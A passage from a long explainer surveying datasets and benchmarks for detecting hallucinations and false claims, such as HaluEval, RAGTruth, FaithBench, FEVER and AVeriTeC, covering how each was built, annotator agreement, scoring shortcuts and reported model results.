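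| With both texts shown | 49.2% | 68.7% | 49.5% |

Giving ChatGPT facts to compare the answer with helped most with questions, raising its accuracy by 14 points. It had probably struggled there largely because it did not know the correct answer. Reasoning helped only with summaries, where the model had a document to reason about. It lowered accuracy on questions by three points, perhaps because reasoning from a wrong belief leads to a wrong verdict.

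When shown both texts, ChatGPT did no better than chance on questions and summaries, which is strange because two answers contain more information than one. Li and colleagues think the similarity of the texts confused it. Always choosing the first answer would also produce a score of about 50%, if the order was random.

Newer models do much better at this comparison. Ballı reports that GLM-5.2, a model from 2026, chose the right answer in 96% of the answer pairs for HaluEval's questions. Ballı used different prompts and asked which answer was more faithful, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the wording of the prompt alone probably doesn't explain a rise from 49% to 96%.

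### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Progress looks slower when models judge one text at a time. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that runs dozens of safety tests on language models, including HaluEval's 30,000 generated items. GPT-4o scored 70.1%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 76.4% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 55.1%. A later paper on the platform, also titled *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), reports 78.3% for the fast version of Grok 4.1. ChatGPT averaged 64.5% on the same three tasks in 2023. Most of the companies' models in the later paper are small or fast versions tested in late 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

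Five Qwen3.5 models in that paper, ranging from 4 to 122 billion parameters, all score between 49.7% and 50.3% on HaluEval. A thirtyfold increase in size would normally make some difference, and the same models score over 83% on FaithEval, a test of whether answers stick to a supplied text. The models may have given the same verdict every time, or the scoring program may have misread their replies. Either way, these scores are probably poor evidence of whether the models can recognise a false answer.

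The version of HaluEval in EvalScope, a general-purpose testing toolkit, would make this kind of problem easier to spot. It also uses only the 30,000 generated items, but it reports precision, recall, F1 and the proportion of "yes" verdicts alongside accuracy. A proportion near 0% or 100% reveals a constant answer. Separate rates for true and false items are useful in less extreme cases too. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports 62.8% accuracy on HaluEval's summaries for one version of KnowHalu, a detection method. That version correctly identified 80.2% of the false summaries but accepted only 45.4% of the true ones.

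HaluEval scores from different sources may also come from different tasks, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) uses HaluEval as one test of models trained to reason, and its dialogue prompt includes background facts that Li and colleagues left out of their basic prompt. In 2023, supplying such facts changed ChatGPT's score only slightly on dialogue but substantially on question answering.

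Researchers also use the dataset to train detectors. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), DeBERTa, a small language model trained as a classifier on HaluEval, reaches 96.7% accuracy on questions, 94.0% on summaries and 83.0% on dialogue, far above the general models in aiXamine. But when the researchers withheld the supporting passage, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries and only from 0.97 to 0.96 on questions. The detector can apparently tell most false answers from true ones without checking them against the passage. Implausible names and numbers may reveal some of them, and length may too, since the instructions allow a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one.

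Despite these problems, researchers still build benchmarks from induced errors. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say they did so because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and expensive to label. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, has about 42,000 pairs of true and false items in English and Chinese. They took more care over quality than HaluEval's builders did. Models from several families wrote the errors, other models scored them, and people checked a selection. On altered factual texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was about 84%, and most of the other models were between 50% and 70%. Models could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50%.

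### Recognising errors and making them

HaluEval measures how well a model judges texts it is given, not how often it hallucinates in its own answers, although the name "Hallucination Evaluation" could suggest the latter. Deniz and colleagues average HaluEval scores with scores from tests of models' own answers and call the result "Hallucination".

Their 2025 results show how different the two abilities can be. The average also includes SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. On this platform, a model passes a question if it answers correctly or admits that it doesn't know. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest HaluEval score in the table, 76.4%, but passed only 27.9% of the SimpleQA questions, so it gave false answers to most of them. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, scored 56.2% on HaluEval but passed 85.8% of the SimpleQA questions, presumably by declining to answer most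 of them. A user choosing between the two by HaluEval score would pick Gemini, which stated far more falsehoods on SimpleQA.

The only figure in HaluEval for a model's own hallucinations is 19.5% for ChatGPT, which comes from instructions chosen because they drew inconsistent responses. HaluEval's successors, such as HaluEval-Wild and HaluEval 2.0, instead test the answers that models write themselves. HaluEval 2.0 has 8,770 questions in five subject areas, according to Bang and colleagues.

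## How do datasets capture the errors that models make unprompted?

To collect natural errors, researchers give models ordinary tasks and have annotators look for mistakes in the answers. HaluEval did this for only 5,000 of its 35,000 examples, but 20 of the 23 earlier detection datasets that Chen and colleagues compared use natural errors. Natural errors take much more work to label than induced ones, because an annotator has to check the whole answer against its source and will often find nothing wrong.

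*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the quartile example, is a large dataset of this kind. It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's request. One question is how to prepare for an ultrasound. The supplied passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for good 3D pictures and weeks 24 to 30 for the best ones. A model answered that weeks 20 to 32 give "the best pictures", which the annotators marked as an error. Both ranges are in the passage, so a detector that only checked whether the answer's numbers appear in the source would miss the error. Swapping a name or a date, as many builders of induced errors do, would rarely produce a mistake like this.

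### Three tasks and six generators

Niu and colleagues used 989 everyday questions, each with three passages, from MS MARCO, a collection based on web searches. They also used 943 news articles to summarise and records of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from the review site Yelp. For each business, the model had to write an overview from a list of attributes, such as parking and Wi-Fi, and up to three customer reviews.

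The prompts for questions and businesses discouraged errors. The question prompts told the model to rely strictly on the passages and to say so if they held no answer, and the business prompts told it not to make up information. The news prompt only asked for a summary of a certain length.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 each responded to every item, producing 17,790 responses in total. The researchers kept the source material short, at about 380 words on average, to make annotation easier.

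### Marking the errors

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field, and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source and all six responses on one page, marked each hallucinated span and assigned it one of four types:

- **Evident conflict:** the data says that a restaurant does not take reservations, and the overview says it does.
- **Subtle conflict:** an article describes a law against "disparaging" trademarks, and the summary calls them "disqualified".
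- **Evident baseless information:** the data mentions takeout, and the overview adds delivery.
- **Subtle baseless information:** a reviewer praises the happy hour, and the overview says it runs from 4 pm to 7 pm every day.

The boundary between evident and subtle isn't very clear, since the invented hours seem at least as obvious as the invented delivery service. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions.

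Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. If each marked about 43% of responses as hallucinated, the same share as in the final dataset, their agreement on responses corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.83.

The labels record faithfulness, but Niu and colleagues also marked the unsupported spans that may still be true. These make up 13% of all 14,289 spans and 29% of the spans in answers to questions. Anyone testing for factuality can leave them out.

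The annotators also marked text as baseless information when a model misread an empty field in the Yelp data. For example, an empty field for outdoor seating means it is unknown whether the restaurant has any, but models often wrote that it had none. Niu and colleagues explained what an empty field means when they prompted models to detect errors, but not when they prompted them to write the overviews. About 18% of the marked spans in the overviews come from this misunderstanding, which better instructions might have prevented.

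### Error rates by model

The table gives the share of each model's responses with at least one marked span, calculated from the published counts.

| Generator | Questions | Business overviews | News summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4.2% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
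| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |
| All six | 29.1% | 68.6% | 29.8% | 43.1% |

GPT-4's hallucination rate on questions is based on 42 hallucinated answers. Niu and colleagues report 48, but their totals for the model and for the task add up only if the number is 42.

They also write that GPT-4 hallucinated least often. It has the fewest spans (485, against 533 for GPT-3.5), but GPT-3.5 has slightly fewer responses with an error. The ranking depends heavily on the rule about empty fields, which accounts for 59% of GPT-4's spans in the business overviews but only 18% of GPT-3.5's. Without those spans, GPT-4 would have 145 in the overviews and GPT-3.5 would have 315.

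In RAGTruth, the two OpenAI models wrote a third of the responses but only 7% of the hallucinated spans. A detector trained on the dataset therefore learns mostly from the mistakes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with few examples of the better generators' errors.

Natural errors can also offer detectors shortcuts. Longer responses tended to contain more hallucinated spans, and errors in answers and summaries were more common towards the end. A detector could do somewhat better by using length and position, without using the source.

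### Biographies with a label for each sentence

When Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) developed SelfCheckGPT, they found no standard dataset to test it on. Like UHGEval's builders, they doubted that the altered texts in HaDes were realistic, so they had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly biographies. They chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones.

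Annotators labeled each of the 1,908 sentences "major inaccurate" (40%) if it was entirely hallucinated and unrelated to the subject, "minor inaccurate" (33%) if it was relevant but partly false, and "accurate" (27%) otherwise.

Because 73% of the sentences are false, a detector that flagged all of them would have an F1 of 84%. Manakul and colleagues instead report the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scoring would get 73% on this measure, the same as the base rate. Researchers still use the dataset, and *FactSelfCheck* (2025) reports an area of 92% on it, which is a good result and 19 points above chance.

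Some passages were entirely invented, which probably makes their sentences easier to detect. Manakul and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which the task was to find the major errors in the remaining passages.

Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and one person labelled the other 89%. Where there were two annotators, Cohen's kappa was 0.60 for the three labels and 0.75 for accurate against inaccurate, so they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was wrong but less well on how wrong it was. When they disagreed, the researchers used the harsher label.

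### Summaries on which detectors disagree

Natural errors take more work to collect from good generators, which make fewer of them. At GPT-4's error rate in RAGTruth, annotators would have to read about 12,700 news summaries to find 1,000 with an error. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) reduced this work in *FaithBench* by labelling only difficult cases. To cover more recent generators than older datasets did, they used summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

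FaithBench ran five popular detectors on the summaries and selected source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing confused or garbled passages left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

The eleven annotators, most of whom specialised in hallucination detection, labelled spans as "unwanted" (contradicted, or unsupported and not factual), "benign" (unsupported, but true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept) or "questionable" (open to dispute). Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place among the generators if only unwanted hallucinations count, but falls to seventh if all three kinds do, because the worst error in 21% of its summaries was benign.

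Even these annotators disagreed in the first round, when Krippendorff's alpha was as low as 0. They then discussed their differences but did not have to reach agreement. Afterwards, alpha was 0.75 for distinguishing consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a separate category. These later scores partly reflect the annotators' influence on each other, so their independent agreement was presumably lower.

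Choosing difficult cases also distorts the error rates. GPT-3.5 made some kind of unsupported statement in 61% of its FaithBench summaries, but in under 6% of its news summaries in RAGTruth. Selection probably explains much of this tenfold gap, though the model versions and source texts may also differ, and some of FaithBench's passages were deliberately confusing, such as one that mixes facts about two people in the same profession. Bao and colleagues warn that FaithBench's rates and rankings apply only to its challenging samples.

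Choosing summaries on which the five detectors disagree also partly explains the detectors' low scores, since at least one of them must be wrong about each summary. GPT-4o, one of the five, had a balanced accuracy of 56%, where chance is 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hallucinated items and the accuracy on sound ones. The best system in the paper reached 62%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 72% on these cases for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a different way of prompting.

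### Publishing the annotators' votes

Most datasets publish only one final label per output, which hides any disagreement among annotators. SHROOM, a 2024 competition for hallucination detectors, publishes five annotators' votes for each of its 4,000 outputs. In *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) took these outputs from models that define words, translate into English or paraphrase. They give the example of a model that paraphrased "I am not sure where my phone is" as a question about how to locate any Android mobile.

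Paid annotators from the platform Prolific judged whether the reference supported everything in each output. They disagreed on 29–32% of the items, depending on the part of the dataset. In one case, they disagreed about whether "cigarette" can refer to anything smokable or only to tobacco. When the vote was 3–2, replacing one annotator could have reversed the majority label.

Careless work may explain some of the disagreement. The five fastest annotators each finished 20 items in under three and a half minutes, or about ten seconds per item. Mickus and colleagues reviewed their votes and those of five randomly chosen annotators, and judged all 200 votes sound because they could reconstruct a reason for each. But two opposite votes on the same item could both pass that test.

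Because the organisers published the votes, they could score detectors on both accuracy and rank correlation. Accuracy measures how often a detector's verdict matches the majority label, and the rank correlation measures whether it gives a higher probability of hallucination to items that more annotators flagged. Always answering "not hallucination" would give accuracies of 59% and 63% on the competition's two tracks, and the organisers' LLM judge reached 70% and 75%. The best teams did better, but their results were consistent with guessing on the hardest items.

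SHROOM's errors are natural in the sense that nobody told the models to write something false, but the distinction between natural and induced errors is not perfectly sharp. For one group of paraphrases, the organisers adjusted the length setting to provoke hallucinations, and for another they kept the candidate least similar to the original.

Its successor, Mu-SHROOM, covers answers by general-purpose language models in 14 languages and requires detectors to find the hallucinated spans. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that annotators often disagreed about the spans and that hallucination varied between languages. Chen and colleagues note that the organisers of both competitions share the individual labels, which researchers can use to study how label errors affect training.

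Mu-SHROOM also uses two scores. The first, intersection over union, is the number of characters marked by both the detector and the annotators, divided by the number marked by either. A detector that marked only "highest" when the annotators' label was "highest 75%" would score 7/11, or 0.64. The second is a correlation between the detector's probabilities and the annotators' votes. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, averaged 0.53 on the first and 0.57 on the second, and describe their ranking as high. Annotators disagree so much over the spans that a perfect score may not be achievable.

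### Questions from real users

Few people ask a chatbot to define a word in the format of a research dataset. Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024), in *HaluEval-Wild*, started with about 100,000 conversations that users had had with ChatGPT. They looked for replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", trained a classifier to recognise the kinds of queries that led to them, and found 8,067 candidates. They kept 500, with 100 in each of five groups:

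- requests for information outside the model's training data
- complex reasoning
- inappropriate content
- requests involving images, sound or video
- confused or mistaken questions

HaluEval-Wild kept only queries that made Alpaca, a weak early chatbot, hallucinate, so Alpaca's 99% hallucination rate on the final set is a result of the selection. GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated on 19% of the queries and GPT-3.5 on 35%, but those figures don't show how often either model hallucinates in everyday use.

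GPT-4 labelled the answers without human annotators. It wrote a reference answer to each query using five search results, then judged whether other models' answers agreed with it. Experts checked 20 of the reference answers and found a hallucination in one (5%), but 20 is too few to infer much about the other 480. Answers stating that the model can't fulfil the request also pass, so a model that declined every request would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

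Zhu and colleagues did not release the models' answers or the labels, according to Chen and colleagues. Researchers can still use the queries to test a generator, but to test a detector they would first have to collect and label new answers.

HaluEval 2.0 varies its questions by subject, covering biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge from Wikipedia. UHGEval uses only news.

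The table compares the main designs. The last column gives the share of labelled items that contain an error. For FaithBench, only unwanted or questionable errors count.

| Dataset | Size | Label unit | Annotators | Agreement | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 17,790 responses | Span | Two per response, sometimes a third | 91.8% on responses, 78.8% on spans | 43% |
| SelfCheckGPT biographies | 1,908 sentences | Sentence | One, or two for 201 sentences | Kappa 0.60 (three labels), 0.75 (two) | 73% |
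| FaithBench | 750 summaries | Span | Two or three per summary, from a group of 11 | Alpha 0.58–0.75, after discussion | 67% |
| SHROOM | 4,000 outputs | Whole output | Five per output | Votes split on 29–32% | 37–41% in the test sets |
| Mu-SHROOM | Answers in 14 languages | Span | Several, with individual votes published | High disagreement on spans | Varies by language |
| HaluEval-Wild | 500 queries | Whole answer | GPT-4 as judge | No human labels on the answers | 19–99%, by generator |

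The agreement figures are hard to compare because they are based on different measures, labels and procedures. The shares of errors are poor estimates of how often models hallucinate in general because they depend on the generators, the tasks and, in several cases, a deliberate search for errors.

### Long texts and ageing generators

These datasets contain few long sources, probably because people find them difficult to check. Half of the passages in FaithBench have between 106 and 380 words, and Bao and colleagues expect longer ones to be harder and more expensive to annotate. But people often use RAG on documents they don't want to read themselves. TRIVIA+ is an exception, with sources of up to 94,000 characters.

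Datasets also become dated as newer models replace the ones that generated their text. RAGTruth's responses come from models of 2023, yet *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses them to test a new detector. Reusing old responses lets researchers compare detectors on the same material over several years. But progress on those errors may not carry over to newer generators, much as the mathematics detector by Min and colleagues did worse on Gemini's answers.

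One remedy is to add new responses to an existing dataset. *LUMINA* (2025) tests its detector on RAGTruth and on annotated Llama 3 8B responses that other researchers contributed. Another is to reduce the human work. *LUMINA* also uses HalluRAG, for which GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia sentences and labelled other models' answers, and people then verified the labels. This makes it easier to add generators, although the answers in HalluRAG come from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The work on evolving leaderboards uses an LLM judge to assess new generators and checks the judge against FaithBench's human labels.

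Other recent datasets extend the method to languages with fewer resources. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,000 Arabic answers, divided equally between Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Experts wrote the questions and verified the correct answers, and Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, an Arabic-focused model, then answered the questions. Of the model's answers, 1,789 (44.7%) contain a hallucination, and the rate ranges from 35% in history to 50% in Islamic knowledge.

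Annotators marked the shortest span that identified each error and wrote an explanation. For example, one question was which chapter of the Qur'an has two verses at which worshippers prostrate themselves. The model correctly named Surat al-Hajj but gave the verses as 18 and 29, when the second should be 77. Annotators marked only "29".

Cohen's kappa for whether an answer contains a hallucination is 0.92, the highest of any dataset here. But it measures agreement between one expert and research assistants who reviewed the finished records. People who have already seen a label and an explanation are likely to agree with the label more often than people who label the answer independently, so the figure isn't directly comparable with RAGTruth's.

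Length is again a clue to whether an answer is hallucinated. Of the answers with up to five words, 20% were hallucinated, compared with 59% of those with 16 to 30 words. Longer answers make more claims and so have more chances to be wrong, but a detector could use length to predict hallucination without any information about Arabic history.

Bekhouche and colleagues generated all the answers in HalluTruthQA-4K with one model, Fanar, to keep conditions constant, and they list this as a limitation. The choice of model can matter a lot, as in RAGTruth, where six models' error rates on the same questions ranged from 4% to 52%. A detector that does well on HalluTruthQA-4K may just have learned what Fanar tends to get wrong, and the dataset can't be used to check this because it has no other model's answers.

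## How are false claims and conspiracy theories turned into test data?

Some fact-checking datasets use false claims that people really made, and others use claims written by paid annotators. The datasets also differ in whether they give the detector evidence. LIAR (2017) has real-world claims without evidence, FEVER (2018) pairs annotator-written claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC (2023) pairs real-world claims with evidence from the web.

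### Political statements without evidence

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) uses 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact had checked, most of them made between 2007 and 2016 in speeches, interviews, advertisements and social media posts. PolitiFact's editors had given each statement one of six ratings: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true or true. Donald Trump said in one statement that gross domestic product is "never below zero". PolitiFact found that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years and rated the statement "pants on fire".

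The journalists needed economic data to reach that verdict. Wang's detectors had only the statement and, in some versions, details about its subject, speaker and setting. The best detector, a neural network, chose the right rating for 27.0% of the test statements from the text alone and 27.4% with all the details. Always choosing the most common rating would score 20.8%. Wang describes the gain from the details as significant, but with 1,283 test statements it amounts to about five more correct answers. Adding any single kind of detail lowered the score. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) found later results of up to 34.5% from the text alone.

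These scores make the detectors look a little worse than they are, because the ratings form a scale but accuracy counts all errors equally. Calling a "barely true" statement "false" lowers accuracy as much as calling it "true". A few labels may also not measure truthfulness, because Wang merged the ratings "full flop", "half flip" and "no flip" into false, half true and true. The names of those ratings suggest that they record whether a politician changed position.

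The details about speakers can also reveal the answer. They include a count of each speaker's past ratings, which includes the rating of the statement being tested, so researchers have to subtract that rating first. A dataset of 10,500 posts about COVID-19, also used in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, has a similar weakness. Its fake posts come from fact-checking websites and its real ones from verified Twitter accounts, so a detector could learn to recognize how verified accounts write without checking any facts.

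### Claims written from Wikipedia

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a system can use evidence. It contains 185,445 claims written by annotators. Each annotator received a sentence from the opening section of a popular Wikipedia page, wrote simple claims based on it, and then altered them in six ways: paraphrasing, negating, replacing something with a similar thing or a dissimilar one, and making the claim more general or more specific. The false claims are therefore induced errors, like those in HaDes, except that people wrote them.

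Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", and selected the Wikipedia sentences that justified the first two labels. For example, one claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Supporting it requires two pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. About 17% of the claims need more than one sentence as evidence.

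The annotators had to set aside what they knew. For example, Thorne and colleagues recommended the label "not enough info" for the claim that Shakira is Canadian if the evidence was a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because people can have two nationalities. Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.68. The researchers checked 227 examples themselves and found four wrong labels, although the selected evidence was sometimes insufficient.

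The FEVER paper's own system looked up pages, selected sentences and then chose a label. It labeled 50.9% of the claims correctly, or 31.9% when it also had to find correct evidence for supported and refuted claims. Random guessing would get about 33% of the labels right.

### Good scores without the evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. It reached 61.7%, only about eight points below NSMN, a leading system that also received the evidence.

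BERT could do this because the annotators tended to falsify claims in the same few ways. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of the claims are refuted. The figure is 88% for "failed to" and 90% for "yet to". During trials, Thorne and colleagues had noticed that annotators often just added "not", so they changed the annotation screen to highlight and discourage such claims. Some annotators may have switched to phrases like "failed to", which are just as easy for a detector to learn.

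BERT had also been trained on Wikipedia, so it might have learned some of the answers there. To test how much such knowledge helps, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only model twice, once with word representations learned from other text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so knowledge about the world probably accounts for only a small part of the result.

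Evidence still helps a great deal. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scores 61.5% from the claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence, so the claims alone account for about half of its advantage over chance. On two datasets of real claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the same model does better without the accompanying sentence. The paper attributes this to the sentence in those datasets not really being evidence.

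Schuster and colleagues responded with a test set on which the claim alone gives no clue to the label. They took pairs of claims and evidence from FEVER and wrote a second pair for each. One original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence describes him as English. In the new pair, both the claim and the evidence call him American. Each claim is supported by its own evidence and refuted by the other pair's, so it appears once as supported and once as refuted. A detector that ignores the evidence will get exactly half of the 956 resulting pairs right.

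BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the symmetric set, and NSMN's fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Schuster and colleagues retrained BERT, giving more weight to claims in which a phrase that usually signals one label appeared with another. This raised its score on the symmetric set to 61.6% and lowered its FEVER score by less than two points. A later method trains the detector together with a deliberately biased one, so that the main detector learns less from claims the biased one can already classify. The best such result listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) is 66.3%.

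The shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Much of the new evidence is invented, and a detector has to treat Tim Roth as American even if its training data described him as English. The symmetric set therefore tests faithfulness to the evidence under harder conditions than FEVER, where the evidence is usually true. Some of its labels are also debatable. One generated claim is that Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California at the age of 15, but the evidence printed in support of it is that he belonged to a Los Angeles gang. Under the rule Thorne and colleagues applied to Shakira, this claim would be labelled "not enough info". Such cases are probably uncommon, since two people who checked 285 pairs agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

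### Real claims with evidence from the web

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, returned to real claims and collected 4,568 of them from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations. They wanted to avoid three faults of earlier datasets:

- Some claims made no sense outside the article they came from. "We have 21 million unemployed" can't be checked until someone says who "we" are.
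- Some labels did not follow from the evidence supplied with them.
- Some evidence was published after the claim, when a fact-checker's verdict might already have been online.

One annotator extracted each claim and added the missing context. A second wrote questions about it, answered them from web pages that predated the claim, and chose a verdict. A third chose a verdict after seeing only the claim, questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and the researchers removed the claim after a second disagreement. They also left out claims that depended on images or video.

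The date limit is approximate because Google's dates are sometimes wrong. Fact-checkers may also have already covered the same claim elsewhere. About 6% of the answers in the development set (500 claims used for tuning systems) come from fact-checking sites.

Each claim receives one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last covers claims that are technically true but misleading, as well as claims on which sources disagree. Around 60% of claims are refuted, since journalists prefer to check claims that look false.

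| Dataset | Claims | Labels | Evidence for the detector | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 12,836 political statements | Six degrees of truth | None | Kappa 0.82 between Wang and PolitiFact |
| FEVER | 185,445 written from Wikipedia | Supported, refuted, not enough info | Wikipedia sentences | Fleiss's kappa 0.68 |
| AVeriTeC | 4,568 from fact-checking articles | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting or cherry-picking | Web pages | Fleiss's kappa 0.50 |

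For LIAR, Wang measured agreement after reading PolitiFact's reports, so its kappa should be higher than the others. For AVeriTeC, new annotators searched for evidence again on 100 claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues prefer a kappa of 0.62, which assumes 25% chance agreement because there are four verdicts. That corresponds to agreement on about 71% of the claims. Labelling every claim refuted would match 62% of the test set's labels, so annotators who repeat the work don't do much better than that.

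### From a claim to a verdict

In November 2020, the American politician Morgan Griffith claimed that the US had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) shows the annotators' work on this claim.

The annotators needed three questions. The first was how much the US emitted in 2007, and the answer was 7,371 million metric tons. The second was when emissions dropped, and the answer gave 6,472.3 million for 2017, 12% less. The third was whether emissions rose after 2017, and the answer cited a preliminary estimate that carbon dioxide emissions increased 3.4% in 2018. The first two answers support Griffith's claim and the third counts against it, so the verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking".

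An automated system has to go through the same stages. In the first system that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built, a language model wrote questions to use as search queries, and the system selected three sentences from the results. It then turned each sentence into a question and answer, which a BERT classifier marked as supporting, refuting or irrelevant. A fixed rule produced the verdict, which was "conflicting" if some answers supported the claim and others refuted it. That rule works for Griffith's claim, but the classifier often mistook background information for a refutation. Even with the annotators' own evidence, only 10% of the claims the system called conflicting had that label.

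The annotators' verdict is debatable. Griffith said only that the country had reduced its emissions, and if all emissions had risen by 3.4% in 2018, they would still have been about 9% below the 2007 level. A fact-checker could reasonably have chosen "supported", but a system that did so would receive no credit.

A verdict counts only if the system's evidence is also similar enough to the annotators' evidence. This similarity is hard to measure because different facts can settle the same claim. To compare drinking in South Africa with other countries, one annotator might look up the country's rank in Africa, while another might look up the litres consumed per person. The original measure compared wording, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.25. But when two sets of annotators worked on the same claims, the average similarity between their evidence was only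 0.22, so many of the human answers would have failed.

### The shared-task results

The organisers have run two text-only competitions on AVeriTeC. The winner of the first scored 63% (*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, 2024), and the winner of the second, in 2025, scored 33.2%. The scores are not directly comparable, because Akhtar and colleagues used 1,000 newer claims and a different measure of evidence for the second competition. They also required every system to run on one graphics processor, use openly available models, and average no more than a minute per claim. Seven teams took part, and six beat the organisers' own system, which scored 20.2%.

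For the new measure, a language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and counts how many of them the system's evidence supports. The verdict counts if the share is more than half. These are the winning system's results for each correct verdict:

| Correct verdict | Share of claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 71.9% | 40% |
| Supported | 22.2% | 18% |
| Not enough evidence | 4.2% | 10% |
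| Conflicting or cherry-picking | 1.7% | 6% |

Nearly 87% of the points came from refuted claims. Only 17 claims were like Griffith's, and the winner scored on about one of them. It also did poorly on numerical claims, scoring 17%, compared with 40% on claims about events or properties.

Systems lose some points because of how they are scored. Human raters judged 79% of 198 evidence samples from the systems mostly or very relevant to the claim, but found that 41% covered little or none of the annotators' evidence. Akhtar and colleagues point out that such evidence isn't necessarily wrong. The new measure follows human ratings better than the old one, with a correlation of about 0.4 for coverage, compared with close to zero.

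The competition was also easier than real fact-checking because each system searched a prepared collection of about 1,000 web addresses per claim, which included the annotators' own sources. The organisers had gathered the rest partly by searching with queries based on the annotators' questions and answers, and a fact-checker with a new claim doesn't have those answers. In a test on 20 claims, searching with the claim alone found complete evidence for six, while the organisers' full set of queries found it for 19.

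Verdicts are easier to compare when the evidence isn't scored. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results on AVeriTeC's development set, where GPT-4o without evidence chose the right verdict for 53.2% of the claims and HerO, which searches the prepared collection, did so for 75.2%. Calling every claim refuted would score 61%, so GPT-4o without evidence did worse than a constant answer, much like several of the models tested on HaluEval.

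### False claims written by models

A language model can also write misinformation, by accident or because somebody asks it to. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, studied whether such text is harder to recognise than misinformation written by people. They had ChatGPT and several sizes of Llama 2 and Vicuna paraphrase misinformation, rewrite it, or write more freely.

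Chen and Shu compared false stories written by people with models' versions that have the same meaning, so any difference in detection must come from how they are written. They found that the models' versions can be harder for both human readers and automatic detectors to detect. They conclude that models can write in a more deceptive style and might therefore do more harm.

The result suggests that the detectors relied partly on style. A detector that compared the claims with good evidence should reach the same verdict on both versions, since rewording a false claim does not make it true. People who read without checking the claims can be misled by style too. So the finding matters more for detectors that read only the text, like those trained on LIAR, than for systems that check evidence, like those in the AVeriTeC competitions.

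Chen and Shu's study used generators from 2023, and newer ones write better. HaluCheck, the 2026 benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, has false texts from newer models but no matching ones written by people, so it can't show whether the gap Chen and Shu found has grown.

### Why "false" is a poor label for conspiracy theories

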